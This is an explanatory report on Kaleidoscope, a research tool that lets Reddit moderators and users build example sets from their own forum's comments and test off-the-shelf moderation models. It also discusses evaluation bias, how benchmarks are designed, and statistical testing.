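# Kaleidoscope: Harini Suresh's system for testing machine-learning models in the setting where they will be used

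## What problem was Kaleidoscope built to solve?

Kaleidoscope is a research system that lets people who know a particular community or workplace test a machine-learning model before relying on it there. Harini Suresh and six co-authors presented it in April 2023 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Their running example is comment moderation on Reddit, a discussion site made up of forums called subreddits, each with its own rules. A moderator can use Kaleidoscope to gather real comments that break one of their forum's rules and see how an off-the-shelf model handles them.

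Suresh's 2023 MIT doctoral thesis, *Context and Participation in Machine Learning*, describes the system and the ideas behind it in more detail. She is now an assistant professor of computer science at Brown University, where, according to her Berkman Klein Center biography, she leads a lab that develops methods for community-controlled AI.

In this report, a *model* is a program that learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A *moderation model*, for example, takes in a comment and scores how likely it is to deserve removal. Developers usually judge a model on a *test set*, a collection of examples with known answers that they kept out of training. A *benchmark* is a fixed, shared dataset on which different research groups score their models to compare them. The score is usually an *aggregate metric*, a single number, such as overall accuracy, that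 averages a model's results over the whole test set. *Context* means the place, community or institution in which people use a model, with its own norms, goals and data.

### How an average hides a failure

Overall accuracy weights each group of people by its share of the test set. If a group makes up a share p of the examples and the model gets a fraction e of that group's examples wrong, the group adds p × e to the overall error rate. When p is small, even a large e adds little to the total, so it can go unnoticed.

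Suresh takes her example from face analysis. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in 2018 that commercial face-analysis products did much worse on dark-skinned women. Such women made up only 7.4% of the images in one common benchmark, Adience, and 4.4% in another, IJB-A. If a product got 30% of them wrong (a figure invented for illustration), those errors would lower its overall accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on Adience and 1.3 on IJB-A (0.044 × 0.30 = 0.013).

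Average accuracy can also rank models in the wrong order. If the invented product errs on 30% of dark-skinned women and 1% of everybody else, its accuracy on IJB-A is about 97.7%. A rival that errs on 3% of every group scores 97.0% and ranks lower, although its error rate on dark-skinned women is a tenth of the product's.

Small groups are only part of the problem, because accuracy also counts every kind of mistake equally. If 20 of a forum's 1,000 comments break the rules, a model that never flags anything is 98% accurate but useless. Different people also care about different mistakes. In predictive policing, as Suresh notes, the police may want to miss as few high-risk people as possible, while the communities they police may care more about how many people the system wrongly marks as high-risk.

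At the time, few researchers looked beyond a model's average score. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, read 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data, which gives little evidence of how the model will perform on data from other sources. Only 26 included error bars. Few papers broke down their results by group, and none included a fairness analysis, even though the oldest dated from 2017, when the subject was already well known in the field.

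### Evaluation bias and deployment bias

Suresh and her thesis supervisor John Guttag had been working on a vocabulary for such failures since at least 2019. They objected that people blamed "biased data" for nearly everything, which didn't help anyone decide what to fix. The thesis illustrates this with two imaginary colleagues. One builds a model to detect heart attacks, finds that it misses more of them in women, and improves it by adding more women's records. The other builds a model to rate job applicants and finds that it gives women lower ratings, but adding more women's résumés changes nothing. His model had learned from people's ratings of past applicants, and adding more ratings of the same kind could not remove the discrimination they contained.

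*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) presented the first version of the framework, with six sources of harm. The thesis has seven: historical bias (accurate data reproduce an unjust world), representation bias (the data contain too few examples of some people), measurement bias (a recorded quantity, such as arrests, is a poor stand-in for the one that matters, such as crime), aggregation bias (one model serves groups that need different treatment), learning bias (the training method widens gaps in performance), evaluation bias and deployment bias.

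*Evaluation bias* is harm that stays hidden because of the data or metrics people use to judge a model. The face benchmarks are the standard example. Suresh traces the problem to the wish to rank models. Researchers need a common dataset and a single number to do this, and they then treat the result as a general measure of how good a model is. The harm can persist in later models too, because developers work to raise the benchmark score and have little reason to fix a harm that barely lowers it.

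*Deployment bias* is harm caused by a mismatch between the problem a model was meant to solve and the way people use it. Suresh gives the example of Kentucky's criminal justice system, which used risk-assessment tools to estimate how likely a person was to commit a crime in future. Citing Collins, she says the developers meant the tools to guide decisions about rehabilitating people in prison, but the tools also influenced sentencing, where they could justify more incarceration on the basis of personal characteristics. Stevenson, who studied Kentucky's tools in use, found that evaluating them in isolation had given people unrealistic ideas of their benefits and consequences. A better test set would not have solved this, because a tool can predict reoffending as accurately as it did in testing and still do harm when a judge treats the prediction as a reason for a longer sentence.

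The thesis puts the difference between the two into notation. Let f be the trained model. Let X′ be the inputs in the test data and Y′ the answers that go with them. The primes are a reminder that both are stand-ins for something harder to record: "paid raters called this toxic" stands in for "this would harm the discussion". The evaluation is then

E = k(f, X′, Y′)

where k is the procedure that turns the model's predictions and the recorded answers into a metric. What happens in the world follows a different formula:

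d = h(f, x, z)

Here x is a new case, z is any outside information relevant to it, and d is the action someone finally takes. The function h covers everything between the model's output and that action, usually people and institutions.

Suppose two forums install the same moderation model. One deletes every comment that scores above 0.5. The other sends those comments to a volunteer, who reads the thread and decides. The evaluation E is the same for both forums, because f, k and the test data are the same, but a comment that the first forum deletes may stay up on the second.

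The notation also shows that evaluation bias can be reduced by changing the metric k or the test data X′ and Y′. Kaleidoscope lets its users influence both. They choose comments from their own forum, state how the model should treat them, and pick the comparison to run. The thesis accordingly presents Kaleidoscope as an answer to evaluation bias. It can help only partly against deployment bias, because its tests do not include h. Before installing a model trained on Wikipedia comments, a moderator may discover that it misses what their forum forbids, and so catch a mismatch between the model's original purpose and its new one. But the test does not show whether tired volunteers will start approving whatever the model suggests, or whether the forum will later use the scores to ban people.

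### What standard tests take for granted

By 2023 many researchers no longer trusted a single accuracy figure. Some reported results separately by race, gender or age, and others measured how well a model withstood noisy inputs or whether its stated confidence matched its success rate. In *Kaleidoscope*, Suresh, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) argue that these methods do not go far enough, because they are mostly meant for developers and still rest on three assumptions.

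One assumption is that somebody has defined success in advance. A stress test of an image classifier, for instance, needs a specific task and a specially prepared set of corrupted pictures. Another assumption is that the data already have labels for the subgroups of interest. They may have labels for age or gender, but the people who use a model often care about categories such as "X-rays with tricky diagnoses" or "aggressive comments", which no one has labelled and which take a long time to sort by hand. The last assumption is that the right behaviour is the same wherever people use the model.

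Subreddits break all three. Reddit had more than two million of them when the paper appeared, and some forbid topics, such as guns or diet advice, that others allow. If a forum bans diet advice, a model makes an error when it lets through a friendly tip about fasting, but a benchmark for toxic language does not count that error. A dataset with labels for insults and threats has none for diet advice. In a forum about losing weight, the same tip may be welcome.

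Many subreddits ask people to "be civil", but moderators interpret the phrase differently from one subreddit to another, and raters disagree about whether a given comment is toxic. Words also mean different things in different places. The thesis cites work by Desmond Patton and colleagues on Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago. Some phrases that might sound aggressive elsewhere were lyrics by a local rapper, and it took people from the community to recognize them.

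The assumption that a model should behave the same way everywhere is the hardest of the three to correct. A company with enough money could define "diet advice" and pay people to label a hundred thousand examples of it. The resulting benchmark would be useful to a forum that bans diet advice, but its results would be misleading for one that welcomes it.

Criticism of benchmarks has grown since then, mostly around language models, and it centres on the related question of whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named after. Researchers call this *construct validity*. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced or used language-model benchmarks and warned that weak links between tasks and the abilities they supposedly measure lead to poorly supported scientific claims and misdirected research. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap*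 (2026), Bean's team had screened 46,114 articles from six major venues and found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, meaning that items were chosen because they were easy to get. Many also used contested or unclear definitions of what they were measuring. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two classical checks to 56 benchmarks, testing whether scores agree with measures of the same thing and whether they differ from measures of other things.

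In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) address the problem closest to Kaleidoscope's. They point out that a "poetry" benchmark may never test for haikus, so someone who wants haikus can learn very little from a good score. Their tool takes a plain-language description of a use and retrieves relevant items from more than 20 suites of benchmarks. It can expose gaps in the existing tests, but filling them requires another source. Kaleidoscope instead starts from the community's own data.

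The two criticisms overlap but are not the same. A toxicity benchmark could have excellent construct validity, accurately measuring what a broad panel of raters finds toxic, and still be a poor guide for a forum that bans diet advice. The better benchmarks that Bean and colleagues ask for would therefore leave much of Suresh's problem unsolved.

### Building an evaluation by hand

An obvious alternative is to sit down with the people who will use a model and design the evaluation with them. Suresh had done this in work published in 2022, which the thesis retells. She and her colleagues built models for activists who record feminicide, the gender-related killing of women and girls. Official records are often incomplete, so the activists search news reports, but most of the results are irrelevant and often distressing. The team's system scored incoming articles and sent each group a daily email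 with the ones most likely to be relevant.

The first models performed respectably in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. The English version reached 84.8% accuracy and the Spanish one 81.6%. In spring 2021, seven groups tried the system for two months. It worked well for groups that recorded every feminicide in a region, but it found almost nothing useful for two organisations with a narrower focus: the Sovereign Bodies Institute, which tracks missing and murdered Indigenous women, girls and two-spirit people, and the African American Policy Forum, which monitors police violence against Black women. The overall accuracy figures had not revealed this weakness. One activist at the institute wrote that she was spending more time than usual because she now had so many more articles to check.

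So the team built separate models for these two organisations. They took articles from each organisation's own records as positive examples and then hunted for near misses, such as reports of police killing Black men, so that the model would have to learn the distinction that mattered. They planned the evaluation in three stages:

- **Quantitative.** They ran cross-validation again, now looking at how many of the 50 or 100 top-ranked articles were relevant, since an activist has time to read only so many.
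- **Qualitative.** They ran the models on live news for about two weeks, with each organisation's own search terms and news sources, and read what came back.
- **Participatory.** The activists used the new models in their normal work for two months, with weekly conversations and a short survey.

The models did much worse in the second stage, on live news, than in the first, cross-validation. For the African American Policy Forum, 99% of the 100 top-ranked articles were relevant in cross-validation. On live news between 7 and 24 December 2021, the model returned 37 cases, of which 12 described Black women killed by police. For the Sovereign Bodies Institute, the figure was 97% in cross-validation, and 10 of 20 live articles described a specific case. These counts are small, and some of the drop occurred because relevant articles were plentiful in the training data but are very rare in the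 news. Even so, the live results show what activists would get when using the models.

The team then added 30 of the false alarms to the policy forum's dataset and retrained the model. Its main cross-validation score fell by 6%, but the team saw fewer new false alarms on live news. Anyone choosing between the two versions by that score would have kept the one that did worse on live news. Suresh's thesis reports no results from the participatory stage, which was still running when she finished writing. That was the only stage in which activists would act on the model's output in their daily work, and so the only one that included the h in the notation.

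All this took a great deal of labour for two organisations, and much of it would have to be repeated for a third. Suresh and colleagues call such evaluations valuable and object only to the amount of work, which recurs whenever a group's needs change. Kaleidoscope is meant to keep the local knowledge while avoiding most of the custom work. Suresh acknowledges a trade-off in the thesis. A general tool can reach many more communities than she could work with one by one, but some of what the feminicide project required, such as labelling types of violence with an understanding of their history, is difficult to automate.

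### The case for shared benchmarks

The drawback of local testing is that if every forum builds its own tests, no one can tell which of two models is better in general, or whether this year's models improve on last year's. A shared benchmark gives every model the same test, so a difference in scores reflects a difference between models, and once the benchmark exists, each further comparison takes very little work. Hutchinson and colleagues criticize current practice, but they distinguish two purposes of testing that explain much of the appeal of benchmarks. A researcher may want to know whether one learning method beats another, and measuring accuracy on data like the training data is a reasonable way to find out. Someone deciding whether to install a model needs to know how it will behave among particular people and systems. On this view, it is a mistake to use the researcher's test to decide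 whether to install a model.

Shared benchmarks can also improve. After Buolamwini and Gebru's study, developers began to test face-analysis systems on more balanced datasets. Suresh acknowledges that this changed the development process and encouraged models that work across groups. It remedied evaluation bias without any local testing. This worked because people agree that a face-analysis system should work equally well on everyone, but there is no such agreement about the goal of moderation.

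Suresh and colleagues suggest that communities could use Kaleidoscope to record which comments they count as, say, sexist, and how a model should treat them. Researchers could pool these tests into a *participatory benchmark* and run every new model against it. Because benchmarks influence what researchers work on, Suresh and colleagues hope this would push developers towards the values of the people affected and show which communities each model serves.

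They suggest this for future work and have not built it. The main difficulty follows from their own argument. Two communities may submit the same comment with opposite instructions, and averaging over them would produce another aggregate metric, in which small communities count for as little as dark-skinned women did in IJB-A. Reporting a separate score for each community avoids that, but loses the single ranking that made shared benchmarks attractive.

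## How does a user turn a few examples into a test?

A Kaleidoscope user works in three stages. In *identification*, they find a few comments that illustrate something they care about. In *generalization*, they use those comments to find similar ones and gather them into an *example set*, a collection of real examples that represents one concept, such as "personal attacks". In *specification and testing*, they state how a model should treat the set and check whether it does. Users can move back and forth between the stages, and a comment found while building one set may become the first member of another.

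### The comments and the models

For each subreddit, Suresh and colleagues collected 10,000 comments that were still on the site and 5,000 that moderators had removed. The removed comments came from a dataset that Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues had studied in *The Internet's hidden rules*, containing 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 top subreddits took down over ten months. Suresh and colleagues chose to make one third of the collection removed comments, which makes rule-breaking comments easier to find, but the collection therefore does not show how common they are in the forum.

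The removals don't provide ready-made labels, because they show that a moderator took a comment down but not why. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019), which analyses over two million removed comments, confirms that the data contain nothing else about the violations. The study labelled more than 40,000 of the comments under eight norms that most of Reddit enforces. A moderator who cares about a rule specific to one forum still has to gather the examples.

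The team loaded two public moderation models. Detoxify, from the company Unitary, was trained on Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had rated for toxicity. It scores a comment on six labels, including threats, insults and identity-based hate. Suresh and colleagues chose it because it was the most downloaded comment-moderation model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with about 2.08 million downloads. Hanu warns in *Detoxify*, the model's documentation, that the model is likely to classify a comment with swear words as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent.

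The other model was trained on tweets. *TweetNLP* (Camacho-Collados, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of language models first trained on large numbers of tweets and then adapted to particular tasks, including identifying any form of offensive language.

### Finding the first examples

Suresh and colleagues demonstrate the system with comments from r/news, a subreddit for news stories. Their imagined user wants to know how a model handles insults against the forum's moderators. Many subreddits remove such insults.

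The screen has three panes. The user searches for comments and builds example sets on the left, and creates tests on the right. The middle pane is a map with a point for every comment, where similar comments tend to appear near one another. The user can hover over a point to read the comment, or select a whole area. Kaleidoscope shows each comment without the post or reply it answered, because the two models also receive it that way.

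A user can start by writing an example from memory, browsing the map, or searching for a word or pattern. In the demonstration, the user searches for "mods", short for "moderators". The system sorts the results into three clusters and lists the most prominent words in each. One cluster contains long complaints and discussions about moderators, another anti-Islamic insults aimed at them, and the third short, more general hostile remarks.

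The user now decides which of these comments belong together. In the demonstration, they leave out the long discussions, pick comments from the other two clusters, and name the set "insulting mods". A moderator of a forum that treats religious abuse as a more serious offence might make two sets instead.

### How the search for similar comments works

Kaleidoscope finds more comments like the chosen ones by comparing embeddings. An *embedding* is a list of numbers representing a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Kaleidoscope computes embeddings with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a program that turns each text into 512 numbers. Its training data included discussion forums, Wikipedia, news and question-and-answer pages (Cer, Yang and colleagues, *Universal Sentence Encoder*, 2018). Because the program was made for general use, it may give similar embeddings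 to two comments that a particular forum would treat differently. The user corrects for this by accepting some results and ignoring others.

Suppose the user has selected n comments with embeddings v₁ to vₙ. Kaleidoscope first computes their mean:

m = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

It then measures the Euclidean (straight-line) distance from m to the embedding of each comment in the collection and returns the closest comments.

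The calculation is easier to follow with two numbers per comment instead of 512. If the selected comments, or *seeds*, lie at (1, 1) and (3, 1), their mean is (2, 1). A comment at (2, 2) is at distance √(0² + 1²) = 1 from the mean, and a comment at (5, 5) is at distance √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the system ranks the first one higher. If the user adds the comment at (2, 2), the mean moves to (2, 1.33) and the next search starts from there, so each choice affects what the user sees next.

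Kaleidoscope groups the results with *K-means clustering*. This method starts with a chosen number of centres and assigns each comment to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its comments, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The user can add a whole cluster at once, which is fast but can include comments they have not read.

In the r/news example, the search found relevant comments that a search for the word "mods" would have missed because they didn't mention moderators. One complained about heavy censorship on the forum, and another angrily asked why somebody had deleted a popular post. The user might then notice the word "censorship" and search the whole collection for it, which brings in comments farther from the original seeds.

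### When the seeds are too different

Averaging works well when the seeds resemble one another, but it can fail when they differ. Suppose a user starts a set called "banned topics" with a comment about guns at (0, 0) and one about dieting at (10, 0). The mean is (5, 0). A comment at (5, 1) that concerns neither topic is only 1 away from the mean. Another comment about guns, at (0, 1), is 1 away from the first seed but about 5.1 away from the mean, so the system would return the irrelevant comment first.

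Search engines have this problem too. The Stanford NLP Group's *When does relevance feedback work* explains that searching from the average of the documents a user has marked as relevant treats them as one cluster, so it works less well when they form several. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes the same failure in newer systems, where a query vector can fall between several groups of documents, too far from any document to retrieve it.

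Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Beyond Single Embeddings* by running four search models on questions with several correct answers. All four did worse as the embeddings of the wanted documents lay farther apart. On artificial data in which each query had five widely separated targets, a model that produced one vector per query found all five at most 21% of the time, while one that produced several vectors always did. The gains from using several vectors were much smaller on two collections of real questions, at 4% and 21%, although the gain on one collection reached 144% among the questions whose answers lay farthest apart. The same geometry applies to Kaleidoscope, but the figures do not show how often its searches fail, because it averages comments that a person has picked, whereas these models compute a vector from the text of a question.

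Kaleidoscope's users can work around the problem by searching from only some of the comments in a set. The moderator with the "banned topics" set could search from the gun comments, then from the dieting comments, and keep all the results together. But users need to realize that the mean is the cause, and the interface gives them only indirect signs, such as a run of irrelevant results.

### When to stop

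Users can't know in advance how many comments a set needs. Suresh and colleagues describe two patterns that users typically see as they repeat the search. In *convergence*, new results look more and more like the comments already in the set and add no variety. In *divergence*, new results are no longer relevant, often because the collection contains few examples of the concept. The r/news search converges after four or five rounds, with 187 comments in the set.

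Convergence shows that the user has exhausted the comments near the current mean, but other comments may also fit the concept. Someone who started only from comments about guns could reach convergence without seeing one about dieting. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that convergence doesn't guarantee coverage. They suggest that a later version could return comments that are similar to the set but sufficiently different from every comment already in it. It could also draw on data from another source when even the nearest results are too far away.

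### Five kinds of test

Once the set is complete, the user states what the model should do with it. Suresh and colleagues compare this statement to a contract because it makes explicit what people expect of the model before they trust it.

The simplest test is an *output test*, which measures how often the model gives the desired answer on one example set. In the r/news example, the desired answer is to flag the comment for removal. The model flagged 64 of the 187 comments (34.2%).

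The demonstration does not name the model, but Kaleidoscope uses Detoxify unless the user switches. Detoxify has an AUC of 0.986 on its Wikipedia benchmark, close to the 0.989 of the best entry in the original competition. AUC measures how reliably a model ranks comments with a label above comments without it. A model can rank comments well and still give many of the labelled ones scores too low to flag. The user can check for this by opening the test, which shows a histogram of the scores and a list of the individual comments. A lower cut-off might be enough if most of the missed insults scored just below the current one, but the forum probably needs a different model if they scored near zero.

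An output test on insults also can't detect false alarms, so a model that flagged every comment on the site would get 100%. To catch this, the user needs another set, made of acceptable comments, and a test that the model doesn't flag them.

The other four tests compare scores. A *concept-level test* compares the model's average scores on two different example sets. An *instance-level test* compares its scores on the same examples before and after an edit, such as adding or replacing a word. Either kind can check for *invariance* (the scores should be about the same) or *directionality* (the scores should differ in a stated direction).

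Let f(x) be the model's score for comment x, let A and B be example sets, and let t(x) be the comment after the edit. The difference in mean score, Δ, is then

- concept-level: Δ = mean of f(x) over A − mean of f(x) over B
- instance-level: Δ = mean of [f(t(x)) − f(x)] over A

The user also needs a threshold e, the smallest difference that matters. A directionality test also needs a sign d, which is +1 if Δ should be positive and −1 if it should be negative.

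| Test | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Reports the share of A with the desired answer | The model should flag xenophobic attacks |
| Concept-level invariance | \|Δ\| < e | Xenophobic and sexist attacks should get similar scores |
| Instance-level invariance | \|Δ\| < e | Adding "lol" to xenophobic attacks should not change their scores much |
| Concept-level directionality | d·Δ > e | Xenophobic attacks should score higher than civil discussion |
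| Instance-level directionality | d·Δ > e | Adding an insult to civil comments should raise their scores |

These conditions follow the prose of the *Kaleidoscope* paper because its table of formulas contains errors, which Suresh repeats in her thesis. The table omits the absolute value from both invariance tests. If set A scored 0.50 lower than set B, Δ would be −0.50, which is less than any positive threshold, so the test would pass despite the large gap. Each directionality formula works only for the direction shown in the example printed beside it. The concept-level formula works when the difference should be positive, and the instance-level one, which subtracts the score after the edit from the score before it, works when the difference should be negative.

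In a small concept-level example with invented scores, the comments in set A score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.65. Those in set B score 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.35. The difference between the means, Δ, is 0.30. With e = 0.10, the invariance test fails because Δ is greater than e. A test that A should score higher meets the size requirement, because d is +1 and Δ exceeds the threshold.

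A few unusual comments could produce a gap by chance, so Kaleidoscope also runs a *t-test*. This gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two sets really had the same average. Concept-level tests use the unpaired version, and instance-level tests use the paired version, which matches each comment with its edited copy. Four comments per set are too few to rely on. For the invented scores, the standard unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.050, right at the usual cut-off, and a common variant that allows the spread of scores to differ between the two sets gives 0.058.

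Like overall accuracy, an average over an example set can hide differences between individual examples. Suppose an edit raises two of set A's scores by 0.3 and lowers the other two by 0.3. Δ is zero and the invariance test passes, although every score has changed considerably. The expanded view shows these changes in a histogram and lists each comment's score before and after the edit.

### Edited comments or real ones

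Earlier testing tools, such as CheckList and Errudite, mostly looked for changes in a model's behaviour by editing its inputs. An edit has the advantage of leaving everything else the same, so if a user replaces "Jewish" with "Asian" in a set of antisemitic comments and the scores fall, the replacement caused the fall.

But the edited comments may not resemble anything people write. Antisemitic and anti-Asian comments draw on different stereotypes and vocabulary, so swapping one word produces odd text. A model could treat that text fairly and still miss much of the anti-Asian abuse in the forum.

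A concept-level test avoids this by comparing real antisemitic comments with real anti-Asian ones. But the two sets may differ in many ways. Suresh and colleagues give the example of antisemitic comments that happen to be much shorter. If the model flags them more often, the user cannot tell whether their content or their length is the cause.

Which test is more useful depends on the decision. A moderator choosing whether to install a model mainly needs to know which abuse it will miss, and the concept-level test addresses that directly, provided the sets are typical of the forum. If antisemitic comments there tend to be short, the model's reaction to length will change how it scores them, and that will affect real people even though length is the cause. A developer trying to repair the model needs to know the cause, and learns more from editing comments. Running both tests can narrow down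 the cause. If the real sets get very different scores but swapping the word barely changes the score, the gap probably comes from other features of the comments.

### When a test finds no difference

The prose of the *Kaleidoscope* paper describes invariance as the absence of a statistically significant difference. That is a weak standard, because a small or noisy set can fail to reveal a real difference. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a conventional p-value can be evidence against the claim of no effect but not for it. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* notes that researchers across the life and natural sciences still treat non-significant results as evidence of no effect, despite repeated warnings. A moderator who compares two sets of four comments and finds no significant difference therefore has very little evidence that the model treats them the same.

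According to the caption to the table of formulas, the p-value must fall *below* a set level, apparently for all the difference tests. This makes sense for directionality, where the user wants evidence of a difference. But it is backwards for invariance, because two sets with identical averages would have a p-value of 1 and fail.

The *equivalence test* is a better tool for this purpose. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains a common version, in which the user decides beforehand on the smallest difference that would matter, then runs two one-sided tests to rule out a difference that large in either direction. Kaleidoscope's threshold e could serve as that smallest difference. In practice, the user can check whether the 90% confidence interval for Δ lies entirely between −e and +e.

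Suppose two sets of four comments have averages 0.02 apart, with scores as spread out as in the invented case above. The difference is far from significant, but the interval runs from about −0.22 to 0.26, so the data are compatible with a gap more than twice the threshold of 0.10. With 100 comments in each set and the same spread, the interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.06, and the user could reasonably conclude that the model gives the two sets similar scores on average. Even this interval is somewhat optimistic for Kaleidoscope, because the calculation treats the comments as independent random draws. The system finds comments by their similarity to one another, so 100 retrieved comments may carry less information than 100 chosen at random.

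## What did the trials of Kaleidoscope find?

Suresh and her co-authors compared Kaleidoscope with two older testing tools on a single task. They also watched 13 Reddit users test moderation models with it.

### Three tools on one task

The subreddit r/funny has a rule against political comments. Suresh and colleagues wanted to know how many such comments a moderation model would flag, so they built the same test with CheckList, Errudite and Kaleidoscope.

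CheckList, described in *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), generates test sentences from templates. The user writes a sentence with blanks and lists words for each blank, and the program produces every combination. Three blanks with ten options each give 1,000 sentences. A language model can suggest words for the blanks. Suresh and colleagues listed political figures by hand, then used the model's suggestions to complete sentences of the form "[figure] is a [adjective] [noun]". They also made sentences about political groups and their views.

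Errudite selects real texts with filters, written in a small query language that can refer to a text's length, its parts of speech or the people it names (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019). Suresh and colleagues wrote a filter for comments that mention anyone on their list of political figures. The filter returned some comments that weren't political, such as one about a cameo by Donald Trump, and missed political comments that named nobody on the list.

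They used Kaleidoscope to search for "Trump", chose some of the results and looked for similar comments. This turned up comments they had not thought of, including ones about Bernie Sanders and gun-owning Republicans.

| Tool | Contents of the test | Size | Share the model failed to flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckList | Generated sentences about political figures | 30,600 | 99% |
| CheckList | Generated sentences about political groups | 8,800 | 86% |
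| Errudite | Real comments naming a listed figure | 124 | 80% |
| Kaleidoscope | Real comments similar to the chosen ones | 272 | 66% |

CheckList works well for testing general language skills, because a template can isolate one feature of a sentence. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on three commercial products that judge whether a text is positive or negative. All three got at least 90% of the test sentences wrong when a negation came at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Errudite is precise, since anyone can read a filter and rerun it on new data. Kaleidoscope is better for topics that people recognize when they see them but can't define by words or grammar. It also lets users look at the data before they decide what to include, whereas someone writing a template has to commit to its wording at the start.

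Suresh and colleagues take the lower failure rate as a sign that the model catches more of the political comments people really write, perhaps because political comments in r/funny tend to be aggressive. That is plausible because the model learned to detect toxicity, and a template produces bland sentences. But the comparison doesn't show that 66% is the right figure for r/funny.

The gap between Errudite's 80% and Kaleidoscope's 66% is unlikely to be due to chance. If both sets were random samples, the gap would be about three times its standard error. The two tools probably gathered different kinds of comments, and the result depends heavily on the mixture. For example, if a model flagged 70% of insulting political comments and 5% of calm ones (invented figures), it would fail to flag 66% of a set in which 45% of the comments were insulting, and 79% of a set in which 25% were.

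Suresh and colleagues influenced that mixture through their choices, and other choices would have given a different failure rate. Their search for "Trump" returned long discussions about race, comments about the election, and short, aggressive insults, and they decided which of these to start from. They also put some of the comments they found into separate sets, including one for detailed discussions of political issues.

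They also ran all three tools themselves, including the one they had designed, so a more experienced CheckList or Errudite user might have written better templates or filters. They had no reference set to compare the results with, though they could have made one by drawing a random sample of r/funny comments and asking the subreddit's moderators to mark the political ones. The model's failure rate on those comments would have been the figure to aim for, and the sample would also have shown how many political comments each tool missed.

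Wu and colleagues found that such results can depend heavily on who does the grouping. They asked ten specialists to recreate a category of error from a published analysis, in which a question-answering model had selected slightly too much or too little text. The participants rated their confidence that they had matched the description at 4.8 out of 5 on average, but their groups covered from 13.8% to 45.2% of the model's errors. Because each person had written down a rule in Errudite, it was possible to see why the groups differed. Two Kaleidoscope users who disagreed about what counts as political would have to work out the difference from two lists of comments.

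### What the Reddit users did

Ten of the 13 participants were ordinary Reddit users and three were moderators. All reported spending at least five hours a week on the site, and each worked with comments from a subreddit they knew. After a 15-minute introduction, they imagined that this subreddit might adopt an automated moderation model, and used Kaleidoscope to judge whether the model would be suitable. Sessions lasted 48 to 62 minutes.

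Participants took 3 to 12 minutes to build an example set, and the sets contained 122 comments on average. Participants often discovered new search terms while building them. One woman who was collecting attacks on liberals noticed the insult "SJW" (short for "social justice warrior") in the results, searched for it, and then thought of "snowflake". Another participant began with a set called "racism", but realized she wanted to separate openly offensive comments from those that hid racist views in long arguments.

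These cases support the idea that looking at examples helps people work out what they mean. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, in which 37 non-programmers built filters for YouTube comments. Participants thought labelling examples was the easiest way to start when their preferences were intuitive but hard to define. However, they generally built better filters, and built them faster, by writing instructions for a language model.

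Most of the Reddit participants' tests were output tests on a single example set. One participant, who knew r/movies, made a set of comments about piracy, which he thought was important for a moderation model to catch there. The model flagged only 8% of them but 98% of his "personal attacks" set, a difference that an overall accuracy figure could not have shown. He doubted that the model would suit r/movies but thought it might help in another subreddit he moderated, where most of the comments that needed removal were insults.

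A moderator of r/TIFU, where people tell stories about their own blunders, tested the model on "fake callouts", comments that accuse a poster of making a story up. The model flagged about 63% of the 85 comments in the set, and the moderator said it was "outperforming all the moderators out there". Suresh and colleagues also give the result as 65%. That figure is more likely to be correct, because 55 out of 85 is 65% and no whole number of comments out of 85 rounds to 63%.

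The discrepancy matters little because the sampling error is much larger. For a random sample of 85, the error is about 1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37 / 85) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 53% to 73%. This set is less reliable than a random sample because it was gathered by similarity.

No one measured how many fake callouts the human moderators catch, so the comparison with them was based on impressions. The model's usefulness also depends on how many false alarms it produces. Suppose 20 of 1,000 comments are fake callouts and the model catches 13 of them. If it also flags 5% of the other 980, the moderators will have to read 62 comments to find those 13.

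Several participants considered a model's individual decisions as well as the percentages. Some read the comments that a model had missed, found them milder than the ones it had caught, and decided that it would still be useful alongside a human moderator. Others lost confidence because the model's decisions seemed random or appeared to depend on unimportant features.

### Small edits with large effects

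Only four participants tested for shifts in the model's behaviour, either by comparing two sets of comments or by editing the comments in one set, but their tests produced some of the study's most striking results.

One participant gathered harmless comments and added "Yes, I'm gay" to the end of each. The average moderation score rose by 26.2% with Detoxify and 52.4% with TweetNLP's model. These are probably percentage points, since Kaleidoscope reports differences in average score. A forum that used either model could remove comments because their writers mentioned being gay.

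Adding "Yes, I'm straight" to the same harmless comments for comparison would have helped separate the effect of the word "gay" from the effect of adding a sentence like that. Another participant found that adding "thanks for reading" to coded white-supremacist comments lowered Detoxify's score by 21%, so even an irrelevant ending can change the result considerably.

Later evidence suggests that the problem is widespread. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) used more than five million queries to audit five commercial moderation services, including products from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The services often relied on words for groups of people, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They flagged too much legitimate content related to Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, while missing hate speech that used indirect language. The audit didn't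 include Detoxify or TweetNLP, so it can't confirm the participant's figures.

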